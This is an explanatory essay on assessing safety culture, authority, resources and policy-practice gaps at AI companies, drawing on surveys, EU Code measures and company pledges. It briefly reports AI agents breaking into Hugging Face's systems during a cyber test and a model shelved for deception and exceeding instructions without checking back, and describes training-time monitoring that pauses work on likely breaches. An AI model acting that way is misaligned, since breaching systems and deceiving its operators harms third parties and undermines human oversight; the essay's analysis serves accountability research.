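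Even when the survey comes first, something else, such as dangerous work, may cause both the poor climate and the injuries. Beus and colleagues found that many questionnaires included items on how risky the job was. These items don't measure climate, but they strengthened its apparent link with injuries. A five-year study by the psychologists Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin, which Morrow and colleagues summarise, provides some evidence about cause and effect. Group climate predicted workers' motivation, motivation influenced their behaviour, and safer behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year. Climate did not predict those accidents directly, and Neal and Griffin attribute this to climate being a more distant cause.

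Among survey measures, workers' ratings of management's commitment to safety were the most dependable predictor of later injuries, with a correlation of −0.30. Ratings of safety procedures had a correlation of +0.19, so workplaces with better-rated procedures had slightly more injuries. But this estimate comes from only four small samples, and there may be no relationship at all. The result gives little support to judging a company's safety by the quality of its documents.

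Under-reporting could hide part of the effect. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. If this fear is more common where safety culture is bad, the workplaces with the worst cultures will have misleadingly clean records. An AI company's count of near misses has the same weakness.

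### Nuclear plants and rare disasters

People who skip a safety check at an AI company are rarely the ones who get hurt. Skipping a test for dangerous chemistry knowledge, for example, puts strangers at risk. In this respect AI companies are more like nuclear plants, where the main danger is to the public and serious accidents are very rare, than construction sites, where builders have a personal reason to wear a harness.

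The survey by Morrow and colleagues covered 97% of US nuclear plants. They invited 6,333 randomly chosen workers and received 2,876 usable responses, about 46 per site. They then compared each site's average score with its performance in the same year and the next. The table gives the correlations for eight of their eleven performance measures. Asterisks mark results that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

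| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
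| Staff injury rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so these are not 13 independent findings. The time order is also weaker evidence of cause than it seems, since a plant that was badly run in both years could have had low morale in 2010 and more shutdowns in 2011 without the first causing the second. Two of the researchers worked for the regulator and the third for the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which had good data but also reasons to want the idea to work.

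The overall culture score was correlated with shutdowns and errors, but it had no relationship with staff injuries in 2010 and no statistically significant one in 2011. A plant's record on cuts and falls may therefore be a poor indicator of how safely it runs the reactor. Similarly, an AI company whose chatbot gives few embarrassing answers could still be careless about the biological or cyber capabilities of its next model.

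None of these measures counts disasters, which are too rare for this method. If each site had a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year, all 63 sites together would have about one every 16 years, too few to compare strong and weak cultures. Researchers have to rely on lesser faults and on investigations after the fact. One such investigation, the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), concluded that the lack of a strong safety culture was an important contributing factor, although its committee had not been instructed to study safety culture. Hindsight is a problem because investigators who know that a plant failed will more easily see weaknesses in its culture. Plants with similar weaknesses and no accident seldom receive the same scrutiny.

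The case that culture affects disasters therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, consistent findings from investigations, and modest correlations between culture and less serious faults. This justifies measuring safety culture at AI companies, but nobody can say how much improving it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

### Asking staff whether they would speak up

England's National Health Service surveys its staff every year about speaking up and publishes the results for each organisation. More than 700,000 people took part in the 2023 NHS Staff Survey. About 62% agreed that they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. Asking both questions is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Legal protection may help staff who are afraid, but it will do little for those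 who expect managers to ignore them.

An AI company could put the same two questions to its staff in a few minutes, but interpreting the answers would be harder. *Determinants of Safety Climate in Industrial Settings* (da Silva, Bornia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of climate questionnaires of 7 to 81 items. Only a small proportion of the studies had checked the answers against safety outcomes, and few had tested whether different groups of workers understood the questions the same way. All the questionnaires came from industrial settings, where "safety" usually means protection from injury. At an AI company, some staff might think of offensive chatbot answers and others of a model that helps build a weapon, so the questions would have to be specific.

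Small teams are also hard to measure reliably. Morrow and colleagues' statistics imply that differences between plants explained only about 6% of the variation in individual scores, because colleagues at the same plant disagreed a great deal. Averaging 46 people's scores cancelled out much of this disagreement, so roughly 73% of the variation in plant averages reflected real differences. If AI staff disagreed as much, the figure for ten-person teams would be about 37%, too low to rank them fairly. Members of such small teams might also doubt that their answers were anonymous. Company-wide results would be more reliable, but they could hide fear within a safety team if thousands of other employees were content.

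### Evidence about AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's index has three indicators on whistleblowing. Two assess whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy and how good the policy is, and the third covers reporting culture and the company's track record. For example, the institute considers the quality scores for Meta's policy reasonable, but undermined by Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company) and by other suppression of dissent. It advises Meta to align its culture with its policy.

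The institute sends its questions on whistleblowing to companies, and their staff might answer differently. No representative survey of staff at the leading AI companies appears to be public, so outsiders have to rely on individual cases.

The most prominent recent case is at OpenAI, which announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said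 they feared that communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that lets outsiders examine its models has to protect some information, and safety researchers can break a legitimate rule. But the effect on climate depends on what the remaining staff believe. Those who accept OpenAI's account may handle documents with more care, while those who accept the researchers' account, or can't tell where the limit lies, may tell evaluators less. The company could become a place where people keep quiet even if both sides are sincere. Anonymous survey results from before and after October would be better evidence of this than either side's statements, especially if the questions covered colleagues, managers and outside evaluators separately.

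### Indicators in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for some of this evidence. Under Measure 8.3, signatories of the code's safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, so that the people responsible for managing severe risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. The measure lists seven example indicators of such a culture. Each is sensible, but a company with a poor culture could appear to satisfy any one of them, as the table shows.

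| Example indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff | They praise the framework and ignore it under pressure |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Managers invite objections after making up their minds |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Safety staff still depend on product managers for promotion |
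| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Staff doubt the anonymity and give favourable answers |
| Staff use the internal channels and the company acts on reports | Staff report minor faults and keep quiet about serious ones |
| The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year | An automatic email is enough |
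| The company does not retaliate against people who take information about severe risks to the authorities | Nobody has dared to do so |

The indicator on internal channels addresses the problem of the unused channel described earlier, because a company gets no credit for an excellent policy unless staff send reports and the company responds. The indicator works best alongside the survey. Heavy use of a channel could mean that staff trust it or that the company has a lot of problems, and survey answers would help to show which. When there are few reports, the answers would help to show whether staff are confident or frightened.

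All seven are examples, so a company can sign the code without running a survey. The measure also doesn't require companies that run one to publish the results. As of early December 2026, none of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index appears to have published such results. Some may well have relevant answers from routine staff surveys that outsiders cannot see. Publishing the questions, the response rate and the company-wide results would reveal very little that a competitor or attacker could use.

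### The objection that culture is not a tool

Kroll and colleagues argue that safety culture grows out of an organisation's history and distribution of power, and they warn against treating it as something a company can install. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers often talk about culture as if it were an operating system. They argue that culture affects which actions seem possible and legitimate but does not itself produce them. A company that adopts another's training course or reporting form should therefore not expect the same accident rate.

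A company can appoint an internal critic and then deny that person independence, information, protection or influence. Kroll and colleagues point out that the appointment then gives an appearance of scrutiny without reducing the risk. This is a strong objection to any scorecard that gives companies credit for having a practice. SaferAI's risk-culture scores, for example, depend on what companies write about such practices.

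The objection leaves open that culture can be assessed, because people can measure things they can't install, such as public trust in a government. Kroll and colleagues themselves rely on assessments of culture, including Vaughan's study of NASA, and staff answers in the nuclear survey gave some indication of later performance. The objection does rule out treating a survey score as a setting that managers can turn up. If a company tied managers' bonuses to the score, some managers would improve the answers by pressuring their staff, and the survey would stop being useful as a warning.

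Kroll and colleagues also suggest checking whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain concerns as decisive, so that staff do not have to win the same argument every time. They think this matters more than permission to raise a concern. An assessor could sample past concerns and check how many changed a decision, particularly when the change delayed work or cost the company money.

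## Authority, resources and time for safety work

A concern that everyone in a meeting accepts changes nothing if nobody there can act on it. Authority is the power to delay or stop a release, and it depends on who can overrule the person using it. Resources are the staff, computing power and information available for safety work. Time is how long testers have with a model before launch.

Safety staff can have enough authority, resources and time, or too little, whatever the company's culture. The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch were willing to speak up but had no power to stop it, so training them to raise concerns would not have helped. A risk officer at an AI company could have the opposite problem. If she has a formal veto but never uses it because the last person to use it lost his job, more formal authority would not help her.

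### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about severe risks and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can override it, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI firmly promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the result depends heavily on who makes that judgement.

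Executives should arguably be able to overrule their safety advisers, because a group with an absolute veto could block a useful product on weak evidence and would have little reason to worry about the consequences of false alarms. This argument is weaker if nobody outside the leadership hears about the override. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. This allows the board to check the executives, although its members probably depend on those executives for much of what they know about a model.

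The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt deployment independently of executive leadership. One reviewer found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. xAI's framework names no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, and reviewers concluded that its danger thresholds were effectively non-binding. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its safety framework. These findings come mostly from documents, so practice may differ.

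Governments can also stop a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. But a government can only act on a danger it knows about. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body if tests showed a model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for unacceptable risk. Z.ai reported that it had a policy of notifying its regulator.

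Employees much lower in a company also have some authority. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then extended its monitoring of models in training, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule makes a pause the default when the teams are unsure, whereas a release with a launch date tends to go ahead unless somebody makes a strong enough case against it.

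### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI had two chances to use its authority over a release in the late summer of 2026. The first involved its Astra model. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

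OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model met the critical threshold and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. GPT-6 Astra came out that month.

In the second case, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

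Outsiders can infer that the test results reached a person or group with the power to cancel a release, and that they used that power. This is better evidence of authority than anything written in a framework. It also shows that OpenAI can cancel a model's release because of its behaviour as well as its dangerous capabilities.

They cannot tell who made the decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, how far the model fell short of the standard, or what would have happened if stopping had cost more. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) points out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so customers already had something new to buy. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

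The faults also made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product, because businesses do not want software that deceives them and exceeds their instructions. The safety team and the sales team may therefore have wanted the same thing. A harder test of the safety team's authority would be a model that customers loved but that also gave novices real help with biological weapons.

One cancellation is weak evidence of how often a company follows its safety staff's advice, because it could happen at a company that always does so or at one that does so one time in ten. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so other companies may have shelved models without outsiders noticing. Cases in which executives overruled a recommendation to delay are even less likely to become public.

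OpenAI now wants checks to start earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on the day it confirmed the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. This would help with dangers that arise inside the company before launch, as the Hugging Face incident did. But the documentation will only be a check if somebody can read it and stop the training.

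### The 20% computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team would lead the work. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

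That summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. This differs from the original promise, which was for research on a problem that had not yet arisen. A company-wide total could include the filters on products already on sale.

The original promise was also smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and pledged 20 of them. If its capacity then doubled every year, it would have 800 units by July 2026, and the same 20 units would be 2.5% of the total. If OpenAI meant to spread the 20 units over the four years, the team would have had only five at a time. OpenAI does not appear to have published accounts showing whether it kept the promise under either reading.

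In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power that models use to produce output). This is a different measure from the earlier 20% figure. If a company with 100 units of compute used 30 for monitored work, monitoring would take about six more, or 6% of its capacity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the estimate.

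This disclosure is narrower than the pledge but easier to rely on. OpenAI requires the monitoring for certain kinds of work, so the computing power devoted to it should grow with that work, without a safety team having to ask. However, this spending is on detecting misbehavior, and the disclosure does not show how much computing power goes to research on making models less likely to misbehave. OpenAI adds that the cost of monitoring varies substantially between workloads.

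### Staff and access

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked in their safety research teams. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Its team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's restrictions, so this number does not count people studying future risks. OpenAI listed eight areas of work, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities, but did not give a headcount.

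Companies disclosed more about the access they give to outside testers. OpenAI gave some of them a "helpful-only" version of its model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and let those who needed it read the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind turned off the safeguards relevant to each tester's subject. This access matters because a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do if someone got past them.

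External evaluators can also lack resources. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly because it lacked the capacity. It was also prioritizing a longer pilot project with OpenAI, in which it assesses some of the most serious risks at regular intervals. Assessments on a regular schedule could reduce the pressure of launch dates, provided that a bad result can still delay a launch.

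### How long testers have

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

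OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation can make up for limited time in some tests. Testing for the rare failure in the earlier example required roughly 300,000 requests, which is about 21,000 a day over two weeks or 100,000 a day over three days. Both rates are possible with enough computing power, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that they capped the number of requests outside testers could send.

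Adding computers speeds up tests that involve people much less than it speeds up automated tests. A trial of whether novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task has to allow them enough time to do it. An expert may need weeks to think of an attack that no automated test includes, and developers need time to repair a fault and check that the repair works. The person who described the late discoveries in GPT-4 was raising this problem of people's time, which OpenAI's reply did not really address.

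More recent figures are sparse. The institute asked for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release, and two companies answered "more than two weeks". The next option on the form was "more than three weeks", so the longest access they gave was probably between two and three weeks. That is much less than GPT-4's testers had, but access to a finished model may matter less if testers have already worked with its predecessors for years.

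Testers can also have plenty of time but test a version that differs from the one released. Google DeepMind told the institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release, and that its published summary did not mention them. Small changes are probably harmless in most cases, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how small these were.

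The delays of 2026 show that testing time can grow again. OpenAI held up Astra for several weeks after its first warning, and said the stricter security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing OpenAI's releases. A company has reasons to exaggerate such sacrifices, so its claims would be easier to believe if it published the number of days for each model.

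### Measures 8.1 and 8.2 of the EU Code

Measure 8.1 of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to defining who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the company. It names four responsibilities. A large company that assigns them as the measure describes, in a way that suits its risks, is presumed to have complied.

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
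|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring risk management | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assuring the board that the system works | A party such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

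The protection in the third row is the most useful, because it separates the executive who checks the risks from those who gain most by launching. But Measure 8.1 gives none of these people a personal veto. Other parts of the code commit a company to adding safeguards and reassessing a model if the company finds the risks unacceptable, but the company again makes that important judgement itself.

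Under Measure 8.2, boards and senior managers check whether the people with these responsibilities have appropriate resources. The measure lists staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power, but it sets no minimum for any of them and does not list time. A company that gave its risk officer two assistants could argue that two was appropriate, and a regulator would need to know a lot about the work to dispute that.

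OpenAI's framework shows how little the public may learn from compliance. For EU purposes, it assigns oversight of severe risks to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary. It contains no figures for safety staff, budgets or computing power, and no explanation of whether the Irish board could stop a release outside Europe.

Officials at the EU's AI Office may also read the evidence for a model's safety when Europeans are already using it. Signatories send the office a report on each model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

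### What companies could count

Most of these factors would be easy to measure. Payroll records show how many people work on safety, computing clusters usually log which team uses which chips, and a company knows when it gave a model to testers and when it released the model.

| Factor | A figure companies could publish | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Releases that safety staff advised delaying, and how many went ahead on time | Single cases, such as GPT-6.1 Astra |
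| Staff | Full-time safety staff, by type of work | Z.ai's "10+" |
| Computing power | Shares of capacity used for safety research and for monitoring | OpenAI's estimate of what monitoring costs |
| Time | Days between giving testers the final version and launch | Two companies' longest period of outside access |

Companies can reasonably object to publishing their total computing power, since this would help competitors, but secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the percentage used for safety work or the number of days given to it. Defining safety work is a bigger problem, because a company could double its reported safety staff by counting people who work on spam filters. The figures would need to separate research on severe risks from ordinary product work, using the same definitions every year.

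Authority is the hardest of the four to measure. If safety staff expect executives to overrule them, they may stop recommending delays, and the company could then truthfully report that it had never overruled anyone. An auditor could avoid this problem by finding every case in which a model crossed one of the company's own thresholds and checking whether the launch date moved.

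## The gap between stated policy and practice

An AI developer has a policy-practice gap when its safety practices differ from its stated policy. For example, it might launch a model that crosses one of its danger thresholds without adding the safeguards it promised. Dishonesty is one explanation for such gaps, but sociologists have studied another since the 1970s. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and programmes because governments, professions and the public expect to see them. Having these structures earns an organisation trust and money, even if the structures do nothing to improve its work. But general rules often suit particular cases badly, and managers who enforced them strictly would expose embarrassing inconsistencies. Many organisations therefore keep the formal policy, let staff work in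 their own way and inspect very little, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

People in a decoupled organisation can be entirely sincere. Managers assume that specialists are doing their jobs properly, outsiders assume the same of managers, and nobody checks closely. Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Customers can inspect a car, for example, but would struggle to tell how much a school has taught its pupils. Customers can judge an AI company's product but not its safety promises, because nobody can see which disasters a precaution has prevented.

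The theory predicts that AI companies' safety policies will resemble each other more than their practices do. The policies are similar. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like the one Anthropic published in September 2023. But companies also copy good ideas, so similar policies alone are not a sign of decoupling.

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) divided decoupling into two kinds. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation does not carry out its policy. In means-ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its goal. They argued that means-ends decoupling becomes more common as outside pressure for accountability grows, because organisations under scrutiny do implement their policies, including ones with unproven benefits. For example, an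 AI company might run every test in its framework and still miss the danger the tests were meant to detect.

### Four ways a promise can fail

Bromley and Powell's distinction works best when a policy is clear enough to break and lasts long enough for someone to check it. AI safety promises often lack one of these qualities. A promise can be too vague to break, or the company can break it, rewrite it before it takes effect, or keep it without reducing the risk.

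One of the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 is especially vague. In it, the companies "commit generally to" empowering trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave Meta credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment does not specify how much protection is enough, or whether a helpful step makes up for a harmful one.

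To prove that a company broke a promise, outsiders need a specific promise and evidence of what the company did, and they seldom have both. They cannot tell, for instance, whether OpenAI kept its 20% computing pledge. Whistleblowing disputes are more likely to become public. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records inconsistent with their whistleblowing policies. The contrast was sharpest at Meta because of the non-disparagement agreement mentioned earlier. Some of the evidence against the other companies consists of allegations. Meta could argue that such an agreement is compatible with a policy that protects reports of danger, so its conduct conflicts more clearly with the policy's purpose than with its wording.

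Anthropic rewrote a promise before it took effect. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If Anthropic reached it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new version has only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic builds a model that falls between the two thresholds, it will not have to give that explanation, although Williams and Freund point out that its new risk reports may contain some of the same analysis.

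A company can also do what it promised and leave the danger unchanged. All 16 companies that signed the White House commitments met the commitment to join or create a forum for sharing information, because they all belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. It was unclear whether members used the consortium to share information about risks, so Wang and colleagues gave only seven companies credit for belonging to a forum where members do share it.

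Comparing companies' current promises with their conduct would reveal only the broken promises. It would miss promises so vague that they are hard to break, promises that companies have deleted, and useless promises that companies keep.

### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues, at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One is whether a company limits access to its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using information available by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

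The average company scored 53%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit 17%.) Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's filters and monitoring, so one theft could undo many other precautions. Eleven companies scored zero, and no company met all three indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

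The eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed about themselves, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and gave a company zero if they found no adequate document. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, included a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security could therefore keep its security promise and still score zero because it published nothing, and its security staff might have good reasons not to publish. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have less to protect.

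High scores can also mislead. The researchers did not inspect any company's security, so a company could earn credit by publishing a convincing description of it. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated media, many of them because they made no audio or image models that needed labels. All 16 met the indicator on reporting what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. The Frontier Model Forum's members may well be more careful than other companies, but they are also large businesses that can afford to document their work. The association also publishes technical reports, partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments.

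The 53% is best read as the share of indicators for which the average company had published enough supporting evidence. It does not measure how many promises companies kept or how much the promises changed their behaviour. A company that already paid outsiders to find security flaws could have scored a point without doing anything new.

The individual scores are more informative than the average. At least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so companies can disclose something about their security without disclosing everything. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI company, received credit for empowering their trust and safety teams. OpenAI did not, although it had the highest total, 83%. A reader who saw only that total would miss a gap in the evidence about whether OpenAI's safety staff had enough authority and resources.

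### How policies fail inside companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. The workers described companies in which policies, practices and outcomes had become decoupled. These workers faced three main obstacles. Companies prioritised product launches over ethics. They also rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, but ethical problems were hard to quantify. Finally, frequent reorganisations cut the workers off from the colleagues and knowledge they depended on.

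Workers took personal risks when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. A gap between policy and practice can arise even when executives are sincere. For example, a product manager might honestly agree to fix a fault after the launch and then move to another team, leaving a successor who has never heard of the agreement. The public would see a policy that the company had not carried out, although nobody had decided to ignore it.

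Interviews like these can't show how common such failures are, and ethics staff may be quicker than their managers to notice that a company undervalues ethics. The study also predates most of today's safety frameworks, which deal with catastrophic risks that executives may take more seriously than the problems these workers raised. But the obstacles are ordinary features of technology companies, and a safety team could easily face them too.

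A pledge to pause could counter the pressure to launch, because it makes the launch depend on the safety work. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its framework, it said it had originally wanted the policy to compel staff to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. It says the policy made it develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

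### The pledge to pause

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pledges to pause if it cannot put the required safeguards in place in time, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic widens the exception to cover competitors that pass a threshold, or are about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops the pledge |
| June 2026 | Anthropic calls for a way to pause AI development, but warns against companies slowing down alone |
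| July 2026 | The Future of Life Institute reports that four companies have weakened or voided their pledges |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model by at least six weeks |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the February change. First, tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it finished. Second, governments had been slower to act than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide some safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against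 the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If Anthropic paused and less careful companies did not, those companies could take the lead, and Anthropic believes it would lose some of its ability to do safety research. In an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

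Critics said that Anthropic had made a promise and broken it. Karnofsky, who led the revision, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always change the policy and had warned that it might if competitors did not make similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong recalled employees explicitly describing the policy as a commitment he should hold the company to. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless.

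Karnofsky is right about the text, because the policy had an exception from the beginning. But the exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. While that impression lasted, Anthropic gained whatever trust a binding pledge would have earned. Critics can reasonably hold Anthropic to what it let people believe.

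Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a well-known pledge would have caused a scandal, while a report that admits to high risk and justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. They still came to view the change more favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports. But it sets the goals and judges its own progress, and it has to submit the reports for outside review only in narrow circumstances.

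Companies other than Anthropic also retreated. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which may explain some of the harsh language. But the exceptions for competitors are in the companies' own documents. If every company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless company can give all the others an excuse to relax theirs.

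The leading companies have since said they would support a joint pause. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a company slowing down alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on. According to the institute, the companies' proposals would take effect only if several well-resourced developers in several countries, including China and the United States, stopped under the same verifiable terms. The proposals do not define what would start or end a pause, and no company has offered to pause first.

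On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, acting alone, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay could grow if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision.

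The delay shows that a company may slow down without a pause pledge, just as it may fail to keep one. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if slowing down were very costly, because the company chose the timing and its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Unlike a voluntary delay, a pledge lets outsiders know in advance when to expect a pause and ask questions if it doesn't happen.

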